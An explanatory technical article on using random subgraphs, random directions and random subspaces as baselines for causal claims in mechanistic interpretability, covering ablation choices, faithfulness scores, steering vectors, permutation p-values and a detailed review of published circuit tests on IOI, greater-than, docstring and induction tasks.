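# Random subgraphs and random directions as baselines for causal claims about neural network circuits

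## Circuits, patching, steering and the purpose of a random baseline

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain what a trained neural network does in terms of its internal parts. Their work on language models often ends in a causal claim about a small part of the model, such as that a few dozen components carry out a grammatical task, or that one direction in the model's internal activations controls whether it refuses a request. They support such claims either by intervening on the part and showing that the output changes, or by switching off everything else and showing that the part still performs the task.

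Disturbing an arbitrary part of a network often changes the output, and an arbitrary part run alone sometimes keeps some of the behaviour, so either result needs a comparison, which a random baseline supplies. Researchers draw components or directions at random, apply the same procedure to them, and see where the result for the chosen one falls among the random results.

### The transformer as a graph

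A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, each vector passes through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which bring in information from earlier positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. Each head and MLP computes an output from the current vector and adds it to that vector. The running total at a position is called the residual stream. After the last layer, a final matrix converts this total into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the higher its predicted probability of coming next.

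Every component adds to the same total, so a head in layer 9 receives the sum of what all the earlier components have added. One can therefore draw the model as a computation graph, with heads and MLPs as nodes and an edge from each node to every later node that receives its output. Circuit researchers commonly cite *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) for this picture. Even small models have large graphs. Wu and Barez (2025), in *Query Circuits*, count 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 heads, and 386,713 in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct.

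### The "Mary and John" task

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) provides the field's most heavily studied example. It tested GPT-2 small on unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the natural next word is "Mary", the indirect object. The task is called indirect object identification (IOI) and is scored by the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". A positive difference means that the model gives the correct name a higher probability than the other name. Across 100,000 such sentences, this happened 99.3% of the time, and the average difference was 3.56, which corresponds to the correct name being about 35 times as probable as the other.

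Wang and colleagues traced most of this behaviour to 26 attention heads. Some detect that "John" has already appeared. Others use that signal to steer later heads away from "John", and a last group, the name mover heads, copies the remaining name to the output. The researchers also found heads that push the model towards the wrong answer and backup heads that take over when the name movers fail, both of which make the circuit harder to score.

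### Circuits and ablation

A circuit is a subgraph of the computation graph that researchers claim carries out a task. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) defines a circuit's complement as all the edges outside the circuit, together with their nodes. Testing a circuit alone requires replacement inputs, because its nodes still expect an input along every missing edge. The choice of ablation determines what those inputs are.

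Zero ablation replaces a component's activation with zeros. It is the simplest choice, but zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may rely on the usual average of an input as a constant offset. Wang and colleagues found the results noisy and instead used mean ablation, which substitutes the component's average over a reference set of inputs. Their reference sentences had the same grammar but three unrelated names, so the average kept the information that a name comes next but not which name. Resample ablation substitutes the component's value from one other input. Shi and colleagues illustrate it with "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19", where the model should continue with a year later than 73. They run the model on the same sentence with 1901 in place of 1973, save the activations, and feed those in along every edge outside the circuit.

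These options can give different circuits for the same model. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) shows this on a tiny transformer whose weights were compiled from a known program rather than trained. At each position, the model outputs the share of earlier characters that are an "x". The only useful information one of its edges carries is the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Zero ablation removes this information and the model fails, so the edge counts as part of the circuit. Resample ablation replaces the edge's value with an identical one from another input, so nothing changes and the edge is left out. The researcher should decide whether tracking positions is part of the task, but the choice of ablation settles this even if the researcher hasn't thought about it.

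### Scoring a circuit

Faithfulness is the usual measure of how closely a circuit run alone reproduces the full model. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, write it as

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m is a task score such as the logit difference, C is the circuit, N the full network, and ∅ the network with every component ablated. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 3.5, the fully ablated model 0.5, and the circuit 2.9. Then f = (2.9 − 0.5) / (3.5 − 0.5) = 0.8, and the circuit recovers 80% of what ablation takes away.

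The score can fall below 0 or exceed 1, even though the formula looks like a percentage. If the circuit above had a logit difference of 4.1, its score would be 1.2. A score above 1 can easily occur when a circuit omits the heads that push against the right answer. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn that a researcher who finds half of the helpful components and none of the harmful ones may seem to have recovered everything, and they call the problem unsolved. If the circuit instead slightly favoured the wrong name, with a logit difference of −0.1, its score would be −0.2.

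A small denominator makes the problem worse. Wu and Barez describe a multiple-choice marketing question on which the full model scored −0.04, or −0.16 when the question was corrupted to stand in for full ablation. A circuit that scored 0.10 received a faithfulness of 2.15, although the scores differed little in absolute terms. Another of their circuits had a faithfulness of −1.57. Such values also occur beyond single questions. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a faithfulness of 3.48 for one circuit and 0.07 for another.

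Papers also score faithfulness differently. The IOI circuit fell 0.46 short of the full model's score of 3.56, and its reported 87% is the plain ratio of the two scores, without subtracting the ablated score. Shi and colleagues use the gap between circuit and model as their score, so lower is better. When Miller and colleagues re-scored the IOI circuit, ablating edges instead of whole nodes raised the median well above 100%, while switching from mean to resample ablation tended to lower the result. Faithfulness scores of 0.8 in two different papers may therefore be barely comparable. Random circuits scored by the same procedure are at least subject to the same quirks, which is a modest reason to include them.

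### Patching and steering

Activation patching copies an activation from a model's run on one input into its run on another. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of running "The Eiffel Tower is in", saving the activation at one layer and token position, then running "The Colosseum is in" with the saved activation in place of its own. If the answer shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation carried the information that distinguishes the two landmarks. It need not carry anything else about the sentence. Both prompts are in English and ask for a place, so patching between them cannot locate the parts of the model that handle these shared features.

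Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish denoising, which copies an activation from the clean prompt into a run on a corrupted one, from noising, which does the reverse. Denoising tests whether restoring a component is sufficient to bring the behaviour back, while noising tests whether the component is necessary, by checking whether corrupting it destroys the behaviour. The two tests can disagree. If the output requires both component A and component B, restoring A alone doesn't bring the behaviour back, but corrupting A destroys it. If either component is enough, restoring A brings the behaviour back and corrupting A does no harm. GPT-2 small has something close to this second arrangement. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name mover heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5% because the backup heads took over, so anyone relying on that test alone would have concluded that the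 name movers hardly mattered.

Steering dispenses with the second input. The researcher adds a fixed vector to the activations while the model generates text, hoping to shift its behaviour. The commonest recipe for the vector is a difference of means, which Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, compute from pairs of prompts that are identical except for a final answer letter, one showing the behaviour and one showing its opposite:

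v = average of [a(prompt, positive answer) − a(prompt, negative answer)]

Here a is the residual stream at a chosen layer. Steering replaces each activation h with h + αv, where α sets the strength. For example, in two dimensions, if the activations average (3, 1) with the behaviour and (1, 1) without it, then v is the difference, (2, 0). At α = 1, steering changes an activation of (0, 4) to (2, 4).

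In Llama 2 13B Chat, adding a vector for corrigibility (willingness to accept modification) raised the average probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83 on 50 held-out questions, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.45. The method does not work this well for every behavior. In the same experiment, the vector for sycophancy slightly lowered the score, from 0.63 to 0.60, when it should have raised it. The method is still a standard choice. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) adopts it as the simpler and well-supported option, and *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) applies it to 50 positive and 50 negative samples.

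### Compared with what?

Suppose a circuit scores 0.8. If random sets of the same number of edges average 0.05, the circuit's particular edges matter, but if they average 0.75, the result mostly shows that the model doesn't need the other edges. Similarly, a steering vector that raises the rate of some behaviour by 40 percentage points is much less impressive if random vectors of the same length raise it by 35. The baseline has to match in size because a bigger circuit tends to keep more of the model's behaviour and a longer vector disturbs it more.

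An arbitrary intervention can appear to work when its effect is measured by logit difference. In a denoising experiment, the corrupted prompt usually leaves the model confident in the wrong answer, with a logit difference of perhaps −3. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that any patch that simply damages the model, flattening its predictions towards uniform, will raise this number towards zero, which looks like partial recovery. A random patch that did similar damage would produce the same rise, showing that damage alone could explain it.

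Some discovered circuits outperform random sets of edges, and others do not. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares each of 75 circuits with 100 random edge sets of the same size, and every circuit ranks above all of its random counterparts. Mueller and colleagues include random circuits as a sanity check on discovery methods. For IOI in GPT-2 small, the random circuits had an average distance from the full model of 0.75, where 0 is perfect, while the best methods reached 0.02 or 0.03. Wu and Barez applied a standard discovery method to individual astronomy questions in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, and its circuits did not outperform random edges until they included about 100,000 edges, 25.9% of the total. They attribute this to the method rather than the model. Some evidence supports this, since a different search found circuits of 5,000 edges that recovered about 60% of the model's performance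 on multiple-choice questions of this kind. A method's failure to outperform random edges therefore does not show that no small circuit exists.

Comparisons with random baselines are older than circuit research. Researchers looking for human concepts inside image classifiers compared those concepts with "concepts" made from random images. Researchers who trained probes to read information from activations also trained probes on random labels. Others tested saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that supposedly drove a decision, on networks with randomised weights. Lincroft and colleagues note that the maps often looked much the same whether or not the model had learned anything.

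To test claims about language models, researchers randomly sample edges or components of the model's graph, directions, or subspaces. A direction is a line through the space of possible activations, and a subspace combines several directions. Researchers can patch the part of an activation that lies in a subspace and leave the rest unchanged. For each kind of object, testing sufficiency requires a different experiment from testing necessity.

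| Drawn at random | Held equal | Does it suffice? | Is it necessary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edges, heads or MLPs | Number of edges or heads | Run them with the complement ablated | Ablate them and run the complement |
| Subspace | Number of dimensions | Patch in that part of a clean activation and look for the behaviour's return | Corrupt that part of the activation and look for the behaviour's loss |
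| Direction | Length of the added vector, or number of directions removed | Add it and look for the behaviour | Remove it from the activations and look for the behaviour's loss |

Patching a subspace needs particular care because it can create the effect that the researcher set out to measure. In every row, the more the random draws vary, the further a chosen part must stand out from them. Judging whether it stands out enough involves p-values and, for directions and subspaces, the geometry of spaces with hundreds or thousands of dimensions.

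## What chance alone predicts

Two random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular, whereas in a plane every angle between them is equally likely. From this, one can largely predict how a random direction should affect a model before running an experiment. Counting gives similar predictions for random sets of edges or heads.

### Random directions and subspaces

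The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions. If we draw two random vectors of length 1 in d dimensions and rotate the space so that the first lies along the first axis, the cosine equals the second vector's first coordinate. The squares of the second vector's d coordinates add up to 1, and it is equally likely to point in any direction, so each square averages 1/d. Positive and negative values are equally likely, so the cosine averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1/√d.

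In the residual stream of GPT-2 small, which has 768 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of 0.036, and about 95% of such cosines lie between −0.07 and 0.07. In Qwen3-14B, which has 5,120 dimensions, the standard deviation is 0.014. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *STEERCHECK*, an audit of steering methods, measured 0.0141 for the random directions they drew in that model. Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013), in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*, show that the angle θ between two random directions in d dimensions has a density proportional to (sin θ)^(d−2). As d grows, this density concentrates around 90 degrees and approaches a normal curve.

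The same reasoning applies to subspaces. The squared length of a random vector's projection onto a fixed k-dimensional subspace is the sum of k squared coordinates, so it averages k/d of the total. *Lecture Notes on Randomized Linear Algebra* (2016) states the equivalent result for a fixed vector and a random subspace. A 192-dimensional subspace of a 768-dimensional space holds, on average, a quarter of the vector's squared length, which corresponds to about half its length. The share of squared length varies little between draws, with a standard deviation of about 0.02.

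Patching a random subspace of that size can therefore have a substantial effect. If patching a whole activation raises the logit difference by 2 and the model responds linearly, patching a random 192-dimensional subspace raises it by 0.5 on average, which is k/d of the full effect, though individual draws vary. A 192-dimensional subspace that recovers 30% of an effect is thus only slightly above the 25% expected by chance.

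### The effect of a random push

The gradient of a score, written g, is the direction in activation space along which the score rises fastest, and its length is the rate of that rise. If a researcher adds a vector of length α to an activation, the score changes by approximately

Δs ≈ α |g| cos θ

where θ is the angle between the added vector and the gradient. This is a first-order, or linear, approximation, which is accurate when the push is small. Suppose a push straight along the gradient raises the logit difference by 3. In 768 dimensions, a random push of the same length typically changes it by about 3 × 0.036 = 0.11, and lowers it as often as it raises it. In 5,120 dimensions the typical change is about 0.04.

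This makes random directions easy to outperform. In 768 dimensions, a steering vector with a cosine of only 0.15 to the gradient is about four standard deviations above the mean, so it beats more than 99.99% of random directions. It still has only 15% of the best direction's effect. A vector built for a different but related concept could easily align that closely with the gradient, so beating random directions is weak evidence that the researcher has labelled the vector correctly.

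Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, point out that the hidden activations of an MLP affect the rest of the model only through a matrix multiplication, so moving them any distance along a direction that the matrix sends to zero leaves the output unchanged. In GPT-2 small, the matrix maps 3,072 dimensions to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect. By the k/d rule, a random direction in the hidden layer has about 75% of its squared length in these dimensions. Random controls of a given length are therefore weaker in this layer than they might appear.

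*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) derives the corresponding result for image classifiers, where the push is applied to the input. In a d-dimensional input space, the distance an image must move along a random direction before its label changes is about √d times the shortest possible distance, which would be a factor of 28 in 768 dimensions. For the best direction inside a random m-dimensional subspace, the factor drops to √(d/m). A random subspace with just 1% of the dimensions thus contains a direction that changes the label at only ten times the minimum distance, so searching a random subspace is much more effective than trying a single random direction.

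### The best of many random directions

Researchers also search by trying many directions and keeping the best. A standard bound in *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023) implies that the largest cosine among N random directions averages at most about

√(2 ln N / d)

For 1,000 directions in 768 dimensions, this gives 0.134. The bound is slightly loose at these sizes, and a refined formula for normal variables, quoted in *On the cover time of the emerging giant* (2018), lowers the figure to about 0.118. That is still more than three times the typical size of a single random cosine. A researcher who selects a direction from 1,000 candidates should therefore compare it with the best of 1,000 random directions or score it on data not used to select it.

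Drawing more random directions soon yields little improvement, though, because N appears inside a logarithm. Reaching a cosine of 0.3 in 768 dimensions would take at least 10^15 draws. Gradient descent doesn't have this limit because it calculates which way to move at each step, so best-of-N figures don't show how well a trained direction can do by chance.

Comparing many vectors with one another raises the largest cosine further, because 1,000 vectors form almost 500,000 pairs. The closest pair among 1,000 random vectors in 768 dimensions should have a cosine of about 0.17, based on the limiting distribution that Cai and colleagues derive. A researcher who computes directions for 1,000 concepts and finds two with a cosine of 0.17 has no reason to think the concepts are related.

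### Random subgraphs

If a random subgraph keeps each edge of a model independently with probability p, it contains all m edges of a given circuit with probability p^m.

| Share of edges kept | 20-edge circuit | 50-edge circuit | 200-edge circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in a million | about 10^−15 | about 10^−60 |
| 90% | 0.12 | 0.005 | about 10^−9 |
| 99% | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.13 |

A random subgraph with nine-tenths of the model usually still misses part of a modest circuit. In GPT-2 small, which has 32,491 edges, 50 edges drawn at random share on average only 0.08 edges with a given 50-edge circuit, so most draws contain none of it.

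How well random subgraphs perform depends on how the circuit works. If the circuit needs every edge, nearly all small random subgraphs will fail, and outperforming them is a weak test. Passing it shows that the chosen edges are better than an arbitrary handful, but not that they are the right ones, because a different working circuit, or the same circuit with 30 useless edges added, would pass as easily. If the edges make separate contributions that add up, a random subgraph that keeps half the edges should retain about half of the effect. Measuring how random subgraphs perform as they grow can help distinguish the two cases.

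Shi and colleagues use this reasoning to predict that, if a single circuit carries out the task, random subgraphs should match the circuit's faithfulness only as often as they contain it. If a fraction η of random subgraphs contain the circuit, we can't expect the circuit to beat those, so the strictest reasonable test requires it to beat a fraction 1 − η. For a 20-edge circuit and subgraphs with 90% of the edges, that fraction is 88%.

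If random subgraphs succeed at the task more often than they contain the circuit, this suggests that the model has other ways to do the task. Suppose the model had five circuits of 20 edges each that shared no edges, and any one of them was enough to do the task. A random subgraph with 90% of the model's edges would contain at least one complete circuit 48% of the time, compared with 12% if there were only one circuit.

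How subgraphs are drawn also matters. Edges chosen at random may not form a complete path from input to output, and without one the subgraph is certain to fail. Shi and colleagues avoid this by adding whole random paths until the subgraph is large enough. Their subgraphs are a fairer comparison, but p^m then only roughly approximates the probability of containment, because edges that lie on many paths are included more often.

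### Random heads

GPT-2 small has only 144 attention heads, so random sets of heads often overlap with the heads under study. If a researcher names five heads and draws five at random from all 144, the chance of drawing at least one of the named five is

1 − (139 × 138 × 137 × 136 × 135) / (144 × 143 × 142 × 141 × 140) ≈ 0.16

One control in six therefore contains part of what it is supposed to control for.

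Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, used a control of this kind. Huang zeroed one head at a time on a task that involved repeating a sequence of words, and picked the five whose removal did the most harm. On fresh examples, removing one of these heads lowered the log-probability of the correct word by 0.412 on average, which cuts its probability by about a third. Random sets of five averaged 0.029. These sets were drawn from all 144 heads, including the five chosen ones, which contribute 5 × 0.412 / 144 = 0.014, about half of the control's mean. This overlap makes the test slightly harder to pass and could hide a real effect if the gap were smaller, but here the gap is too large for it to change the conclusion. Huang's second control, which matches the layers of the chosen heads, excludes the heads themselves.

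### From random draws to a p-value

Suppose a researcher compares a chosen circuit with B random ones, and k of the random ones do at least as well. A p-value is the probability of doing this well by chance, and the obvious estimate is k/B. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, explain why the correct value is

p = (k + 1) / (B + 1)

If the chosen circuit were another random draw, it would be equally likely to take any of the B + 1 places in the ranking. Its chance of finishing in the top k + 1 places is therefore (k + 1)/(B + 1). The other formula, k/B, gives zero whenever no random draw does as well as the chosen circuit, implying that chance could never produce such a result. Interpretability papers sometimes make this mistake. One of Shi and colleagues' tests, which shuffles scores instead of drawing circuits, uses k/B and gives a p-value of 0.000.

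The correct formula can't give a p-value below 1/(B + 1), where B is the number of random draws. That minimum is about 0.0099 with 100 draws and 0.001 with 1,000. Huang's chosen heads beat all 1,000 random sets, so the reported p = 0.001 is the smallest value the test could have produced. It would have been the same if the heads had beaten the best random set by only a small margin.

More draws lower the smallest possible p-value only if there are enough different items to draw. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves the formula exact for permutation tests when the draws all differ from one another and from the original. If a researcher compares one head with the other 11 in its layer and it beats them all, the p-value is 1/12, or 0.083. Redrawing the same 11 heads 1,000 times and applying the formula would wrongly give 0.001.

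Testing many things at once requires a stricter threshold, because some will pass by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. To test all 144 heads at an overall level of 0.05, each head needs a p-value of at most 0.05/144 = 0.00035, which requires at least 2,879 random draws per head. The Holm correction is slightly less strict. It multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. Luo and colleagues compared a steering vector with three families of random directions at a threshold of 0.01. With 100 draws per family, the smallest possible corrected p-value was 3/101, or 0.030, so the vector couldn't have passed however large its effect was. They therefore raised the number of draws to 320.

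Dividing k by B causes the most serious errors here, because it can give a p-value of exactly zero. Phipson and Smyth consider 30,000 genes, none with any real effect, and 1,000 random draws for each. About 30 genes would get a p-value of zero by chance, and no correction for multiple testing could remove these false positives, since zero times any number is zero.

Shi and colleagues use a different p-value to compare a circuit with random circuits. They test whether the circuit beats more than 90% of all the random circuits one could draw. With 100 draws, it has to beat at least 96 for the result to be significant at the 0.05 level. If it beats all 100, their p-value is 0.9^100, or about 0.00003, while the ranking formula gives 0.0099 for the same data. Both are correct, but they are for different hypotheses, so the smaller p-value is not stronger evidence.

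Each of these p-values is valid only if the researcher chose the circuit or heads without looking at the data used to score them. The top five heads out of 144 will outrank nearly every random set on the examples used to pick them, even if all the differences between heads are noise. Huang therefore chose the heads on half of the examples and scored them on the other half.

### Why z-scores can mislead

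Some researchers instead report a z-score, the number of standard deviations between the chosen result and the random average. Converting this to a probability assumes the random results follow a normal curve, and they often don't. In Huang's random control, the 5th percentile was 0.062 below the mean and the 95th was 0.084 above it, so large values were more common than they would be under a normal curve with the same mean and spread.

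The scores of random subgraphs can be far more lopsided. Suppose a circuit has 50 edges and works only when complete, and each random subgraph keeps 90% of the model's edges. About one subgraph in 194 contains the circuit and scores 1, and the rest score 0. The mean is 0.005 and the standard deviation 0.072, so the circuit's own score of 1 has a z-score of almost 14. A normal curve would give a score that high a probability below 10^−40, instead of the true one in 194. With only 100 draws, there is a 60% chance that no subgraph contains the circuit, in which case the standard deviation is zero and the z-score can't be calculated. Counting how many draws score as high as the circuit avoids the problem.

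### Where the linear estimate fails

The estimate for a random push holds only when the push is small, and steering often uses large ones. The next term in the approximation is

½ α² vᵀHv

where v is the direction of the push and the matrix H describes how the gradient changes from place to place. Reversing the push flips the sign of the linear term but not of this one, so it need not cancel out over many random directions. It also grows faster, since doubling the push doubles the linear term and quadruples this one. The √d rule of Fawzi and colleagues has the same limitation. It requires the boundary between two labels to be nearly flat, over a longer distance for a random push than for the shortest one.

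Normalisation layers cause a similar problem. Before an attention head or MLP reads the residual stream, one of these layers rescales it to a roughly fixed length. Suppose the stream has length 100 and someone adds a random vector of length 100. The two are nearly perpendicular, so the sum has a length of about 141, and rescaling shrinks the original content to 71% of its former size. If the random vector has length 300, only 32% is left. Every signal the model was using gets weaker, even though the random vector has a cosine near zero with each of them.

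When components are redundant, like the backup heads in GPT-2 small, the effects of removing them separately don't add up. Removing either of two heads alone may do no harm even though removing both does. Huang's random sets can't reveal this, because Huang averaged the results of removing five heads one at a time and never removed all five together.

The measured effects of random directions depart from the linear prediction. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) used a single random direction as its control, which lowered the measured behaviour by 6.58 and 7.81 percentage points at two large strengths. One direction could do that if it happened to align with the gradient, but the average effect over hundreds of directions should be close to zero if the linear estimate holds. Luo and colleagues' 320 random directions produced, on average, 26.5% of the steering vector's effect, with the same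 sign.

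## Discovered circuits against random subgraphs of the same size

In 2024 Shi and colleagues turned the comparison with random subgraphs into a formal test and tried it on six circuits that other researchers had described. Two are in tiny transformers compiled from known programs, so the correct circuit is known in advance. One program computes the share of "x" characters, as in the earlier example, and the other reverses a short sequence.

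The other four circuits come from trained models. The IOI and greater-than circuits are both in GPT-2 small. The greater-than task is to complete "from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year. The induction circuit is in a two-layer model without MLPs and continues repeated text, for example by completing "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" with "ley". The docstring circuit is in a four-layer model, also without MLPs, and predicts the next argument name in a Python function's documentation.

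### Running the circuit alone

To test sufficiency, Shi and colleagues run a circuit with everything else ablated and take the squared difference between its score and the full model's, averaged over examples. This average, F, is zero for a perfect circuit. For comparison, they build random circuits by adding whole random walks from input to output until the circuit has at least k edges, and they draw 100 of these for each value of k. If C is the published circuit and R a random one, the null hypothesis is

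P( F(C) < F(R) ) ≤ q*

with q* set to 0.9. Under this hypothesis, C is closer to the full model than at most 90% of random circuits are. The researchers count how many of the 100 random circuits C beats, and a binomial test gives the p-value.

The test is easiest when k equals the size of the published circuit. Raising k makes it harder because the random circuits keep more of the model. At 100% of the edges, the random circuit is the full model, so any imperfect circuit must fail the test. The IOI and greater-than circuits still beat random circuits that keep 90% of the model's edges, while the docstring and induction circuits beat those that keep up to 30%.

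A small circuit can outperform a random subgraph with nine-tenths of the model's edges because the task usually depends on some of the edges left out. In GPT-2 small, the missing tenth is about 3,200 edges, all carrying activations from a sentence with different names or a different year.

Shi and colleagues plotted the test results alongside the chance that a random circuit contains the published one. The two curves roughly mirrored each other, as they should if each circuit is the only way the model does its task. The docstring and induction circuits had similar test results but different chances of containment, so the researchers concluded that the induction circuit comes closer to the ideal.

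### Knocking the circuit out

A second test, which Shi and colleagues call partial necessity, removes the circuit and runs the rest of the model. Its null hypothesis is

P( F(model without C) > F(model without R) ) ≤ q*

with the same q* and the same number of draws. R has as many edges as C, but the researchers drew it in two ways. When they drew it only from edges outside C, knocking out C did significantly more damage in all four trained models. When they drew it from the whole model, so that it could include some of C's edges, the IOI, greater-than and induction circuits still passed. Knocking out the docstring circuit was not significantly worse than knocking out a random circuit of the same size.

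One proposed explanation for a circuit failing this test is that every edge in it may be essential. Removing any one edge would then ruin performance on the task, so removing a random circuit that includes even one of these edges would do as much damage as removing the whole discovered circuit. Such overlap is more likely in a small model, where a random circuit of the same size covers more of the graph.

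The researchers then knocked out larger random circuits, which should do more damage. It did with zero ablation, but with resample ablation, knocking out the entire model did less damage on the IOI and greater-than tasks than knocking out the circuit alone.

Resample ablation could produce this result because of how it replaces activations. Knocking out the entire model means running it on the corrupted sentence, which in the IOI task contains neither "Mary" nor "John", so the logit difference should be near zero. When only the circuit is knocked out, its edges carry activations from the corrupted sentence, while all the other edges still carry activations from the real one. If those other edges push the output towards "John", the logit difference falls below zero. Suppose it is 3.5 for the full model, 0 with the entire model knocked out and −0.5 with only the circuit knocked out. The squared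 differences from the full model are then 12.25 for the entire model and 16 for the circuit, so knocking out the circuit appears to do more damage than knocking out everything.

Shi and colleagues attribute this to artefacts of the evaluation data and conclude that knockout damage alone is not enough to judge a circuit. F measures how far the score has moved from its normal value, not how much information about the task the model has lost. The IOI and greater-than circuits would pass this test even against the whole model, so passing it against random circuits of the same size is weak evidence for them.

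### Finding unnecessary edges

A circuit could pass both tests while containing many useless edges. Finding them requires knowing how much the score typically changes when a useless edge is removed. Shi and colleagues estimate this with "inflated" circuits. They add a random path to the published circuit, assume that the path is irrelevant to the task, remove one of the new edges, and record the average absolute change in the score. They repeat this 10,000 times for the IOI and greater-than circuits and 1,000 times for the others.

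They then remove each of the circuit's own edges, one at a time. The null hypothesis is that removing the edge changes the score more than at least 90% of the reference removals do. If they reject it after a Bonferroni correction for the number of edges tested, they count the edge as unnecessary.

The IOI and greater-than circuits had unnecessary edges, while the induction circuit and both compiled circuits had none. When the researchers removed edges starting with the least important, the greater-than circuit stayed faithful after losing about 50% of its edges, and the IOI circuit after losing about 20%. The IOI circuit's faithfulness rose and fell during the removal, probably because some of its heads push towards the wrong answer.

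The paper is inconsistent about the docstring circuit. According to the main text, the circuit passes, but according to an appendix, fewer than half of its edges differ significantly from the reference edges. The main text adds that even though the circuit passes, some edges could be removed without affecting faithfulness, because the reference effects were all close to zero. When reference effects are that small, an edge's effect can differ significantly from them and still be almost zero.

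Two further tests compare the circuit with the full model instead of with random circuits. In the equivalence test, the circuit should outscore the full model on half of the inputs, give or take ten percentage points. The IOI circuit outscored it on 24% of inputs, docstring on 10%, greater-than on 7% and induction on 3%, so all four failed. In the independence test, knocking out the circuit should leave a model whose score on each input is statistically unrelated to the full model's. Of the four, only the induction circuit passed, though the researchers did not measure how often either test misses a real difference. Both compiled circuits passed every test run on them.

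| Circuit | Beats random circuits with up to | Knockout worse than random (whole model) | No unnecessary edges | Equivalence | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 90% of edges | Yes | No | No | No |
| Greater-than | 90% of edges | Yes | No | No | No |
| Docstring | 30% of edges | No | Main text yes, appendix no | No | No |
| Induction | 30% of edges | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The size of the largest random circuits that a circuit can outperform is evidently a poor guide to its quality. The induction circuit did best on the other tests but stopped outperforming random circuits when their size reached 30%, while the greater-than circuit still outperformed them at 90%, even though it didn't need half of its edges. The induction and docstring circuits have few edges and are in small models, so random paths cover them sooner as the random circuits grow.

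### Later comparisons

In *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition*, Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) applied the sufficiency test to circuits of attention heads. Their method splits each activation into a part that comes from a chosen head and a part that doesn't, then carries the split forward through the layers to calculate the head's contribution. The circuits contained 5.5% of the heads for greater-than and 31.3% for docstring. For IOI, where the researchers treated each head at each position in the sentence as a separate node, the circuit contained 0.4% of the nodes.

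For IOI and greater-than, these circuits beat at least 80% of random circuits with up to about 60% of the model's size. For docstring, they did so against random circuits with up to 80% of the model's size. The "80%" in the paper's summary, "80% more faithful", is the share of random circuits beaten, not how much more faithful the discovered circuits were. Hsu and colleagues drew random circuits only ten times. Even a circuit that beat all ten would have a p-value of 0.8^10, or 0.107, in the binomial test, so ten draws can't establish at the usual 0.05 level that a circuit beats more than 80% of random ones. Hsu and colleagues also picked the most faithful of their own circuits for each task, an advantage the random circuits did not have.

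They also made a more demanding comparison between circuits from contextual decomposition and circuits of the same size that earlier researchers had found by hand. The hand-made circuits were more faithful, which shows how much room for improvement there can be above a random baseline.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* has larger samples. It compares 75 circuits with 100 random edge sets each, and every circuit beats all of its random sets. The circuits come from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and the task is copying. The input is five words followed by a sixth, then ten unrelated words, then the first five again, and the model must output the sixth. The researchers found each circuit with ACDC, which goes through the edges and deletes any whose removal barely changes the model's output. On average, this left 31% of the edges in the smallest model and 3% in the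 largest.

The random sets that these circuits beat were a weak baseline, though, because the researchers drew edges uniformly without requiring them to connect. They also tested EAP-IG, a faster method that uses gradients to estimate each edge's importance, and kept as many top-scoring edges as the ACDC circuits had. In the four larger models, these edges recovered only 2% to 15% of the full model's accuracy, compared with 79% to 99% for ACDC. The researchers note that picking edges one by one can produce disconnected sets. If edges selected for their importance do this badly, edges selected at random are unlikely to do well.

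In another control, the researchers started with a core of edges shared by all the circuits they had found separately for common and rare words. Adding the edges that ACDC had selected for only one type of word raised accuracy by 12 to 76 percentage points, depending on the model. Adding the same number of random edges contributed only 1% to 3%. These random edges joined a circuit that already partly worked, so disconnection is a less likely reason for their failure.

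The study did not compare its circuit knockouts with knockouts of random subgraphs of the same size. Removing any of the circuits cut accuracy to below 0.5%, but in the smallest model this meant removing about a third of all edges. Removing a random third would leave a given 20-edge circuit intact only about once in 3,300 draws, so random knockouts would probably have been just as destructive.

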